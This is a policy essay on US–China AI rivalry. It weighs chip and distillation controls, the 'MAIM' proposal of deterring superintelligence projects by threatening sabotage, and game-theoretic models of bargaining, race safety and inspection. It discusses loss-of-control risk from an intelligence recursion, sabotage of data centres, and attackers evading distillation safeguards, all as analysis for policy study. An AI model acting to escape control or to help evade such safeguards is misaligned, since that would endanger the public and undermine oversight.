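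American companies may already be cutting off distillation without delaying model releases. They now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. It also expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, and Chinese resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. But to the extent that the safeguards work, delaying releases would prevent less copying, so adding the full benefits of both measures would overstate their combined effect.

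Delaying releases would also make the American lead harder to see. If American companies held back their models for an extra six months and China was six months behind, the best models on sale in the two countries would be about equally good. That would be a problem for the lead-first plan, which depends on Chinese leaders recognising that they are losing.

There is also little agreement about how large a lead would be enough. Aschenbrenner names a figure, which is about three times the current lead. But when Qian visited Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it would have room to slow down, and none of them had a clear answer when she asked how far. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

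### The restrictions of November 2026

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule targeting rented computing power. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips, and those already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

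A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were already having trouble. Its article, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Two of them said Z.ai (also called Zhipu) had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but was behind schedule. One blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into 2027.

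Moonshot's major releases usually come about six months apart. One source said the company expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and that its next flagship might not appear until mid-2027. Another source said Moonshot was finding it so hard to collect data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that it had begun to distil Google's and Meta's.

GLM-5.5 was late almost as soon as the rule took effect, so the rule can't have caused much of the delay. If the sources are right, the early damage came from the safeguards. Kyle Chan of Brookings would expect this order. He says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation affects the later stages of training, and so the smaller updates between flagships, while losing computing power hurts the huge initial training runs that flagships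 need.

Estimates of the rule's effect are still forecasts. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters provide about a third of the computing power that China can use for its most advanced models. The six months in the title refer to a delay in the growth of China's computing power, and the gap in capability is likely to be smaller, according to the article. By IFP's figures, losing a third of its computing power would set China back by only about two months. That figure is an average, and Moonshot, which rents most heavily abroad, would probably be set back further.

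Much also depends on enforcement. The rule exempts computing power that companies use only to recommend videos or products, and the firm that runs the two largest data centres in question gets 69% of its revenue from one video company, probably ByteDance. The rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. Mint adds that the large Chinese companies have stockpiled many Nvidia chips and that middlemen might be able to rent more in Japan or Kazakhstan.

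Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combined effect of the measures a "total lockdown" in the short term, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). In the longer term, Chinese companies may be able to switch to domestic chips. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei chips. If that model performs well, the restrictions will have delayed Chinese labs less than their supporters hope.

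Anthropic thinks closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could lock in a lead of twelve to twenty-four months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, so it has an interest in the policy. The lower end of its range is close to what ChinaTalk expects if distillation stops, and the upper end matches Aschenbrenner's two years.

### If AI speeds up AI research

A six-month lead could become more valuable if AI sped up research. At the present rate of progress, six months equals about seven points on Epoch's index. If American companies used AI to do research three times as fast, they would gain about 21 points in six months. At the tenfold speed that Aschenbrenner expects, they would make five years of progress in the same period. Chinese companies might speed up in the same way half a year later, but until then they would fall further behind.

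When AI speeds up AI research, a short lead becomes more useful for winning but not necessarily for being careful. A country that is six months ahead can still pause for only six months before its rival catches up, however far apart their models are. Those months would be more useful if AI also sped up safety research, which is possible but hard to count on.

Epoch's index shows no such acceleration up to September 2026, with the best score rising in a fairly straight line for two years. If an acceleration does come, the American advantage in chips should help, because automated researchers need computing power to run. However, AI research is mostly writing software, and according to ChinaTalk, Chinese models are closest to American ones in software and have copied the most there.

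## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

If AI research speeds up enough to turn a six-month lead into an overwhelming one, China will have a good reason to stop the leading American project before that happens. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a national policy based on this danger. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. They expect a rival to sabotage any country's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War.

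Their strategy also includes nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and the most dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states. And they want the United States to stay competitive by making AI chips and drones at home and admitting more foreign AI scientists.

### Why a bid for sole control might fail

If an American project were about to hand all of its research over to AI, a step that Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, China would be in danger whether or not the project succeeded. If it worked and the Americans stayed in control, they might soon have weapons that China could not resist. If they lost control, the AI might threaten everyone, including the Chinese. Chinese leaders would therefore disable the project. American leaders would not start it, because they could work out in advance that China would never let them finish. The same reasoning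 would deter a Chinese project.

The risk of losing control gives even a friendly government a reason to object. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials in a race would accept at least a 10 percent risk of disaster. When scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

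A government that wanted to stop a project would begin with spying and covert sabotage. If those failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against things unrelated to AI. The paper calls missile strikes "likely unnecessary". The leader could try to protect its data centres by burying them, but construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction.

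In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* is partly a reply to that idea. A giant computing site in the desert would be easy to see from space, and the paper argues that China "would not sit idle waiting to accept the US's dictates".

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts that either country could get so far ahead, since they are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion could turn those months into an overwhelming advantage, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that it won't. Test scores have shown no such leap so far, but Chinese leaders could act out of fear of one.

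### Strength without a decisive lead

Supporters of winning a lead first would like much of this strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and they expect countries to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. They would license sales of advanced chips, assign more inspectors to catch smugglers, and design chips that report which country they are in. They want chip factories in the United States because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut off the supply of the best chips.

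McGuire would use chip controls to push China further behind, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly want to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states. They would urge China to guard its own chips for the same reason, and they compare this to the American programme that helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet collapse.

The two strategies differ on the decisive lead. If the MAIM argument is right, the United States would never win one, because the attacks would come while its lead was still growing. An attack that set the leading American companies back by six months would erase roughly all of the present lead, and four such attacks would erase even a two-year lead. Lead first therefore works only if Chinese leaders overlook the danger while they can still act, and then see it clearly enough to accept a deal.

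Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on very tight security, which Hendrycks and his co-authors advise against. They would protect AI companies against terrorists and rogue insiders but not against the best foreign spies. Keeping those spies out entirely could take years and drive away the Chinese citizens who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and it would alarm Beijing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a narrow range in which security is strong enough to keep the technology from non-state groups but weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects.

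A laboratory that is open to sabotage is usually open to theft as well. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Delaney points out that if China can keep stealing American models, it may never fall far enough behind to need sabotage. But he adds that China may have too few chips to compete even with stolen models. If so, the tighter chip controls that the lead-first strategy depends on would give Beijing a stronger reason to attack by removing its safer option of catching up.

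### What the two governments would have to tell each other

In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues say governments only have to recognise the situation they are in. But to keep the standoff stable, each government would need to know what kind of project the other would attack and what steps it would take. Otherwise it might mistake a limited cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. Both governments would also need a way to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots.

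The United States and China might even promise not to fortify their data centres. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. That treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew to build more defences. A promise about data centres would presumably last only as long as both countries preferred the standoff to a chance of winning a decisive AI lead.

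A government could also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, by offering to leave a project alone in return for being allowed to see inside it. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using AI inspectors, which would examine a facility's code on site and report only whether the facility was building a dangerous new model, but it acknowledges that this is speculative. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments will hurry to develop such methods without a strong reason. They think mutual vulnerability would supply one, and they call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation".

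So early talks are part of all but the crudest form of deterrence. They have to take place before either country is close to superintelligence, because a warning is useless once the rival has built it. This puts Hendrycks closer to the case for opening talks now than his language of sabotage suggests. He also hopes for an eventual agreement under which, after a period of economic growth and better relations, several countries would jointly supervise a slow intelligence recursion and share the benefits.

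These talks would be unusual, however, because American officials would have to discuss how they might attack Chinese companies and listen to Chinese officials discuss attacks on American ones. The incident channel that the two governments announced in 2026 might help them determine whether a failure was an accident or an attack, but it falls far short of an agreement on which attacks to expect.

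### Retaliation and prevention

Under MAD, a government responds to an attack that has already happened. If one country launches its nuclear missiles, the other can still destroy the attacker with missiles hidden in submarines. Because those missiles would survive, a president who receives an uncertain warning can wait for better information.

Under MAIM, a government has to act against an AI system that its rival has not finished building and may have promised never to use. If it waits for proof, it may be too late to act. Uncertain evidence can therefore become a reason to attack, whereas under MAD it is a reason to wait.

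Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on preemption and say that critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that it works even if the victim can't identify the attacker, because a country that expects sabotage will be reluctant to invest in its project.

Iran offers little reassurance, because it had no nuclear weapons to answer an American attack with. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, and *Superintelligence Strategy* cites this as evidence that a rising rival can tempt a government into preventive action. But the United States decided against it, even though China did not yet have a bomb. Today both countries have nuclear weapons, so an attack would be much riskier for the attacker.

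The two kinds of deterrence also threaten different losses. A country that starts a nuclear war loses its cities, whereas a country that races for superintelligence may lose only the project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, argued that this might not deter anyone, because a country that stops voluntarily gives up the same project it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well try. Apart from the wasted money, the main thing that could deter it is the risk of a wider war, which Hendrycks and his co-authors want to avoid.

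Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a country that races regardless. Such a country would have to spend time and money protecting its data centres, and it would reveal its intentions by refusing inspections. If its rivals made clear that they would attack fully automated research first, it might choose a less dangerous method. These are real advantages, but they would not stop the country from racing.

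### Seeing the project in time

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments will find it harder to follow each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Satellites can't show what the chips in a data centre are doing, and public releases lag behind the best models.

Spies can supply some of the missing information. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, which would let a capable intelligence service learn a good deal about their work. That access may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI may improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage infeasible. Governments could then threaten each other only with missiles, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable.

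Even a government that could see everything a rival AI project was doing might have little time to react. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, has argued that a recursion could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put it at months to years. At the tenfold speed-up that *Superintelligence Strategy* uses as an example, the project would make ten months of progress for every month a foreign government spent deciding what to do.

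### Where to draw the line

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recalls an earlier proposal to use force against AI projects. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI, whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. His plan assumes that outsiders can detect a certain level of progress and interrupt it before anyone builds AI smarter than people. MAIM relies on the same assumption, but without a treaty that sets the limit in advance.

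Hendrycks would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research. But AI may take over the research gradually. Delaney warns that a country could also expand its computing power and training runs in small steps, leaving its rival no obvious moment to intervene.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the line that would trigger sabotage can be vague. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots flying near NATO countries, who are careful even though they don't know exactly what would get them shot down. But both sides can see a blackout or an aircraft in foreign airspace. With AI research, the two governments could disagree about whether anything had happened.

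States could talk to clarify what would provoke sabotage, or they could start with small attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state can use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. But if the rival blames the damage on a software bug, the sabotage may delay its project without warning it. An attacker that wants to be understood has to give up some secrecy.

### How long sabotage would delay a project

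The biggest AI projects are currently fairly good targets because they need billions of dollars' worth of equipment in a small number of places. Hendrycks and Khoja also think powerful countries could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also says large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, but questions whether governments could keep sabotaging them and whether they will develop the means to do so quickly enough.

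Delaney says a country that expected attacks might train its models across many sites or underground. He thinks this would take the United States a lot of time and money, and that China might catch up in the meantime. These defenses could therefore defeat the sabotage but still use up the American lead. Estimates of how much delay each attack would cause are largely guesswork.

The United States can also slow China down with chip controls, without attacking anything. China has fewer such tools, and blockading Taiwan to cut off American chip supplies might start the war China was hoping to avoid. Beijing may therefore have to consider sabotage sooner than Washington does, especially since it is behind.

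### The risk of war

Rehman and colleagues worry that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early, and they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these words describe the attempt to dominate everyone else, and that sabotage is self-defence. They blame the danger of escalation on the race for superintelligence, which would frighten governments even if no one had thought of MAIM.

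*Superintelligence Strategy* is right that the fear would exist anyway, but it also recommends that governments build up their ability to attack AI projects, and those preparations could themselves be frightening. If American engineers found Chinese hackers inside a data centre, they would have trouble telling whether the intrusion was a warning or the start of a war. Many data centres also serve the economy and the armed forces, so an attack could look more serious than the attacker intended.

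A deal between Washington and Beijing would not cover everyone with a reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States then backs down at 60%. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted.

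His figures are guesses, and he notes that they affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. Taken at face value, though, they imply a 42% chance of attacks that delay American AI by at least as long as its present lead. In two-fifths of those cases, or about 17% overall, the United States refuses to back down. These odds are a serious problem for a plan to win first, and they also make MAIM risky to rely on for safety.

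### Making second place survivable

Two of the three RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the two countries rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience, which they want to use to discourage conflict without holding back American technology.

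Their approach borrows from the Cold War. Once each superpower had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, neither had to hurry to strike. A country that could cope with its rival reaching advanced AI first would likewise have less reason to sabotage the rival's projects, and more time to negotiate. This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage.

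Resilience would help most if AI progress is gradual and the leader's advantage is limited. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, as both Hendrycks and Aschenbrenner think it might, even the best preparation might not keep a country in second place safe.

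## What a lead is worth in bargaining

A larger American lead could make China more willing to accept a deal, or only more suspicious. Political scientists have worked on versions of this question for decades, mostly to explain why countries fight wars that leave both of them poorer. Their models give some support both to winning a lead first and to opening talks now, and much depends on how quickly the lead grows.

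### How strength sets the terms

A government will reject any deal that leaves it worse off than no deal would. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a strong country with an 80% chance of beating a weak one. War would harm both, so they would do better to divide what is in dispute roughly in proportion to their strength.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) calculates the least each side will accept as its chance of winning multiplied by the fraction of the prize that would survive a war. If the strong country has an 80% chance of winning and a war would destroy a tenth of the prize, the strong country will insist on at least 72% and the weak one on at least 18%. They can bargain over the remaining 10%, which is what they save by not fighting. If the strong country had only a 60% chance of winning, its minimum would fall to 54%,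 so a bigger lead is worth having even if nobody fights.

A country can reject a deal without going to war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) groups war with limited strikes, covert operations, sanctions and arms races as costly attempts to preserve a country's power. China could contest an American lead by building more missiles, stealing models or, as MAIM predicts, sabotaging data centres. The sound part of McGuire's argument is that if tighter chip controls make China expect to do worse in such a contest, it should accept terms that it would refuse today.

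However, China has to believe that it would do worse. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that governments often fail to agree because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan's leaders were willing to compromise if the Russians were too, but many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Japan could not easily correct them, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and a detailed account of how Japan planned to win would have helped them to prevent it. American officials would have a similar problem if their best evidence were an unreleased model that could break into Chinese networks, because a convincing demonstration would show the Chinese which flaws to fix.

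### The promise a rising country cannot keep

Bargaining can also fail when both sides know exactly how strong they are, if they also know that one of them will soon be much stronger. The rising country would like to promise not to take advantage of its strength, and the other would like to accept. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know that the promise will be worthless once the balance has shifted. This is the commitment problem in Aschenbrenner's offer. Fearon stresses that the declining country may prefer to fight while it still has a chance because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

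A simplified version of Fearon's model has two periods, now and later. In each period, the leader and the follower divide a prize worth 1, and later payoffs count w times as much as payoffs now. The leader would win a share p1 in a contest now or p2 in a contest later, leaving the follower 1 − p1 or 1 − p2. Contesting reduces the follower's payoff by c in each period, and a contest now settles the division for both periods.

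If the follower contests now, it gets (1 + w)(1 − p1 − c).

If the follower waits, the leader can give it at most the entire prize today, worth 1. Later, the leader will offer just enough to make a contest pointless, which is 1 − p2 − c. The most the follower can get by waiting is therefore 1 + w(1 − p2 − c).

The follower does better to contest now if the first amount is larger than the second. After the common terms cancel, that means:

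w(p2 − p1) > p1 + c

The left side is how much the leader's position will improve, weighted by how much the future matters. Suppose w is 10, p1 is 0.6 and c is 0.2. A contest now is then worth 2.2 to the follower. If the leader's share will rise only to 0.65, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.8, so the follower bargains, because it can get up to 2.5 by waiting. If the leader's share will rise to 0.95, the left side is 3.5 and the follower contests. The formula would give the follower a negative payoff in the later period. Even if the leader can't push that payoff below zero, waiting is worth only 1, less than the 2.2 from contesting now.

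Both sides would prefer some deals to this contest. If contesting lowers the leader's payoff by 0.2 per period as well, the leader gets 4.4 from a contest and the follower gets 2.2. A permanent 60–40 split would give them 6.6 and 4.4. The leader would willingly promise such a split today, but with p2 at 0.95 it could take the whole prize later, and the follower can foresee this.

With these numbers, the leader can let its share grow to 0.68, but any further growth provokes the contest it hoped to avoid. That is a difficulty for Aschenbrenner's plan, which is meant to take the United States from a modest lead to a decisive one. McGuire's lead of eighteen to twenty-four months might be closer to the case in which the follower bargains, but then American terms would also improve only modestly.

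The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when a single shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize and both governments care a great deal about the future, bargaining breaks down when the follower's chance of winning suddenly drops by more than 25 percentage points. If the same decline comes in small steps, the two sides can adjust the terms each time. A growing lead would therefore be less dangerous if AI progress were gradual, and more dangerous if there were an intelligence explosion.

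A concession can itself shift the balance of power. Powell discusses Fearon's earlier result on bargaining over territory with military value. If each piece of land adds only a little to the winner's strength, the weaker country gives up one piece after another and never fights. But if the next piece contains a mountain pass that would greatly improve the other side's chances, the weaker country may fight to keep it. Aschenbrenner's offer requires China to abandon its superintelligence project, which seems much like giving up the pass. A limit on both countries' projects would be easier to accept if it didn't leave one of them far ahead.

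The two-period model assumes that the follower can fight back without losing too much. If it lost more than about 0.31 per period by fighting back, instead of 0.2, it would wait even if it expected to end up with nothing, as long as the leader gave it all of today's prize. A contest that might lead to nuclear war could easily cause a loss that large. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives this as one reason to doubt that either country would start a preventive war, and adds that officials may dismiss a decisive AI advantage as science fiction. But it also notes that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that visible signs of an intelligence explosion would make officials take the danger much more seriously.

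In the model, the leader's growth is also inevitable, whereas the United States would have to choose to build a decisive lead. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, whose argument Coe and Vaynman summarise, found that this difference matters a lot. If the follower could see every step the leader took, it could threaten to punish the next one, and the leader might decide not to take it. Arming, or a war to prevent it, then happens only when some steps are secret. An agreement could also limit the growth itself, so the follower would not need to trust the leader's promises about its later behaviour.

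### Tying the winner's hands

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could make such a promise believable. They assume that American leaders might acquire AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival, and look for ways the United States could convince those countries that it would not use the AI that way.

An obvious method is to promise in public, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. An aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it had a decisive advantage, unless the damage to its reputation would be worse than giving up world dominance. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving China if the deception worked. Foreign governments usually punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate next time, but a country with overwhelming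 power might not need their cooperation.

Leaders and their motives can also change. Fearon's models assume that governments' motives stay the same, but one president's promise reveals little about what the next president will want, or what the same president would want after gaining far more power. Aschenbrenner argues that a constitutional democracy deserves more trust than a dictatorship. That only partly answers the objection, because a democracy can stop its leaders from doing some things but also replaces them regularly.

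Patell and Guest put more hope in "foreclosure guarantees," steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten another country's survival. They discuss AI hardware that would prevent systems from having certain capabilities, and they describe the more ambitious mechanisms as speculative. To offer such guarantees, the United States would have to give up some of the power that makes a decisive lead attractive.

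They think reassurance becomes much easier if China is uncertain. Chinese leaders may doubt that AI can give a country such an advantage, that the Americans are about to get it, or that they would abuse it. In the two-period example, suppose the leader's share will rise to either 0.95 or 0.65. If the follower can't end up with less than nothing, it contests only if it thinks a rise to 0.95 is more than 20% likely. It could therefore tolerate a 40% chance of a decisive American lead if it thought the Americans were no more than 50% likely to exploit that lead. Modest reassurance is therefore useful, but 20% is a low threshold, and a government whose survival was at stake might act on less.

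### When waiting pays for the leader

So far this section has covered the follower's choice. The leader has to decide whether a better deal later is worth the risk of waiting. All the numbers in this calculation are invented and only show how it works.

Suppose a deal now is worth 0.6 to the United States, and that even with the deal there is a 5% risk of an AI catastrophe, in which everything is lost. The deal now then has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57. If the United States waits, it can get a deal worth 0.9 if it pulls ahead, but only 0.3 if it does not. If q is the chance of pulling ahead and r is the risk of catastrophe along the way, waiting has an expected value of (1 − r)(0.3 + 0.6q).

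When the risk of waiting, r, is 5%, no higher than the deal's, waiting is the better choice if the chance of getting ahead is above 50%. That chance has to be above about 62% when the risk is 15%, and above about 77% when it is 25%. Once the risk passes 37%, waiting is the worse choice even for a country that is certain to get ahead.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use 15% as the risk of catastrophe from racing. They base it partly on surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. But those surveys cover the whole transition to superintelligence, and the extra risk from delaying a deal by a year or two could be much smaller.

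Roussel and colleagues also consider the case where a catastrophe is worse than losing the race. If a catastrophe counts as −1 instead of zero, the chance of success the United States needs at a 15% risk rises from 62% to 81%. An official who worries about human extinction would count it as even worse than −1 and would rarely want to wait. An official who thinks the extra danger is close to zero only has to judge whether the United States will probably get further ahead.

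Supporters of winning a lead first would object that a deal signed today might not last. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that China breaks it and the United States ends up with 0.3. The deal is then worth 0.5 instead of 0.6, before allowing for catastrophe. Waiting becomes the better choice if the chance of getting ahead is above 33% when waiting carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, or above 43% when that risk is 15%. Doubts about whether China would comply can therefore matter as much as doubts about whether the United States would get ahead.

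The calculation also treats the chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe as fixed and separate, although both depend on what China does. If a push for a bigger lead provokes sabotage, the United States is less likely to get ahead and more likely to have a disaster. The calculation also leaves out the option of signing a small agreement now and negotiating a larger one later, which might mean giving up very little.

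### How closeness affects safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model that supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a long lead lets a country be careful. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

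The teams also have a level of enmity, which measures how much they mind losing. It runs from 0, where a team is just as happy if its rival succeeds, to 1, where it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster. When all the teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, enmity is 0.5 and the leader has a safety level of 0.4. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it about a 20% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, there is a 40% chance of a success worth half as much to the follower as its own, so the two options have about the same expected value. The follower therefore has no reason to cut its safety to win, and the leader doesn't have to reduce its own safety below 0.4. If the leader were any more careful, the follower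 would have a reason to overtake it.

Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.25 would raise the leader's safety to 0.8. The lead-first strategy is meant to increase the lead, and the talk-now strategy is meant to reduce the enmity. But a country might increase its lead in a way that also increases enmity, as Stimson feared when he warned in 1945 about Soviet suspicion. If enmity grew in the same proportion as the lead, the leader would be no safer than before.

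Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams usually take more risks when they know more about one another. In one example, two fully hostile teams race, and their capabilities can differ by as much as 2. If neither team knows any team's capability, even its own, both choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster. The risk rises to one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if each knows both, because a team that can see a close rival behind it reduces safety to stay ahead.

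The model describes a race without any agreement, so this is not necessarily an argument against governments sharing information about AI. Once there is an agreement to slow down, secrecy makes it easier to cheat. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a longer delay between building a model and releasing it lets a company build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar finding by Fudenberg and Koh, that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. So longer testing before release, which would slow China's copying, could also make an agreement to slow down harder to keep.

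The race model includes only the winner's safety, a weakness that matters a good deal for the lead-first strategy. A real Chinese project could have a serious accident while in second place, and falling further behind might make it more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a simplified AI race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game played by volunteers is only weak evidence about governments, but a government that was falling behind could plausibly become desperate.

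Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result with two governments that can either race or pause. When they are nearly level, they tend to race, because each fears that the other will win. When one is well ahead, it may choose to pause, but the one behind may keep racing if it sees a small chance to overtake and doesn't worry enough about losing control. A larger American lead might therefore make the United States more careful, but not China.

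Armstrong and colleagues also leave out time. The teams in their model choose a safety level once and never learn anything, whereas real companies can discover that a method is dangerous or copy a safer one. Some later race models are even less useful for judging a lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players that learn about safety at the same fixed rate, so neither can be ahead.

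### What inspectors learn

If fear of cheating is the main obstacle to a deal now, inspection is the obvious remedy. Coe and Vaynman argue that secret cheating can't by itself explain why countries so rarely limit their weapons, because a country that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. If inspection had no side effects, there would always be a deal that both sides preferred to an arms race, however tempting it was to cheat.

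But inspectors looking for banned weapons may also learn how to attack a base, how good the country's other weapons are, or which officials are unhappy with the government. An agreement therefore has to let inspectors see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection does both. This is another commitment problem, because the inspecting country can't credibly promise not to use what it has learned.

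Coe and Vaynman use it to explain Iraq's strange behaviour before the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what the inspectors found to help overthrow it. The government had good reason to worry, but its obstruction meant that inspections could never convince the world that the programmes were over.

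The great powers had a similar problem between the world wars. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover the weaknesses of its own forces. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could track without inspections.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be hardest when the banned activity is small, fast and similar to civilian work, and when it takes place near other secrets. Factories that make nuclear material are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without going everywhere, but a workshop that turns the material into bombs could be on any of many military bases. For the same reasons, Coe and Vaynman think cyber weapons would be harder to limit than warships.

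AI falls somewhere in between. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and in the United States private companies own most of them. But inspectors would have to go inside to find out what the chips are doing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors could gather detailed information about a data centre's hardware, vulnerabilities and security systems. That information would be very useful to a government considering sabotage.

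The exposure can be reduced. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from military sites and from other data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would inspect only the largest clusters and design the inspections to protect trade secrets. American drug companies cited trade secrets when they lobbied against biological weapons inspections in the 1990s. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests adding satellite images, security cameras and suppliers' records, though it concedes that an underwater or otherwise well-hidden data centre would be hard to find with these methods.

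A larger American lead would help with part of this problem. If American AI could detect violations from outside, as McGuire expects, China might not have to admit inspectors. But the same AI would help the United States learn more from anything inspectors saw, which would give China a stronger reason to keep them out. A larger lead would also give the United States more reason to refuse Chinese inspectors, since they could learn more from a visit.

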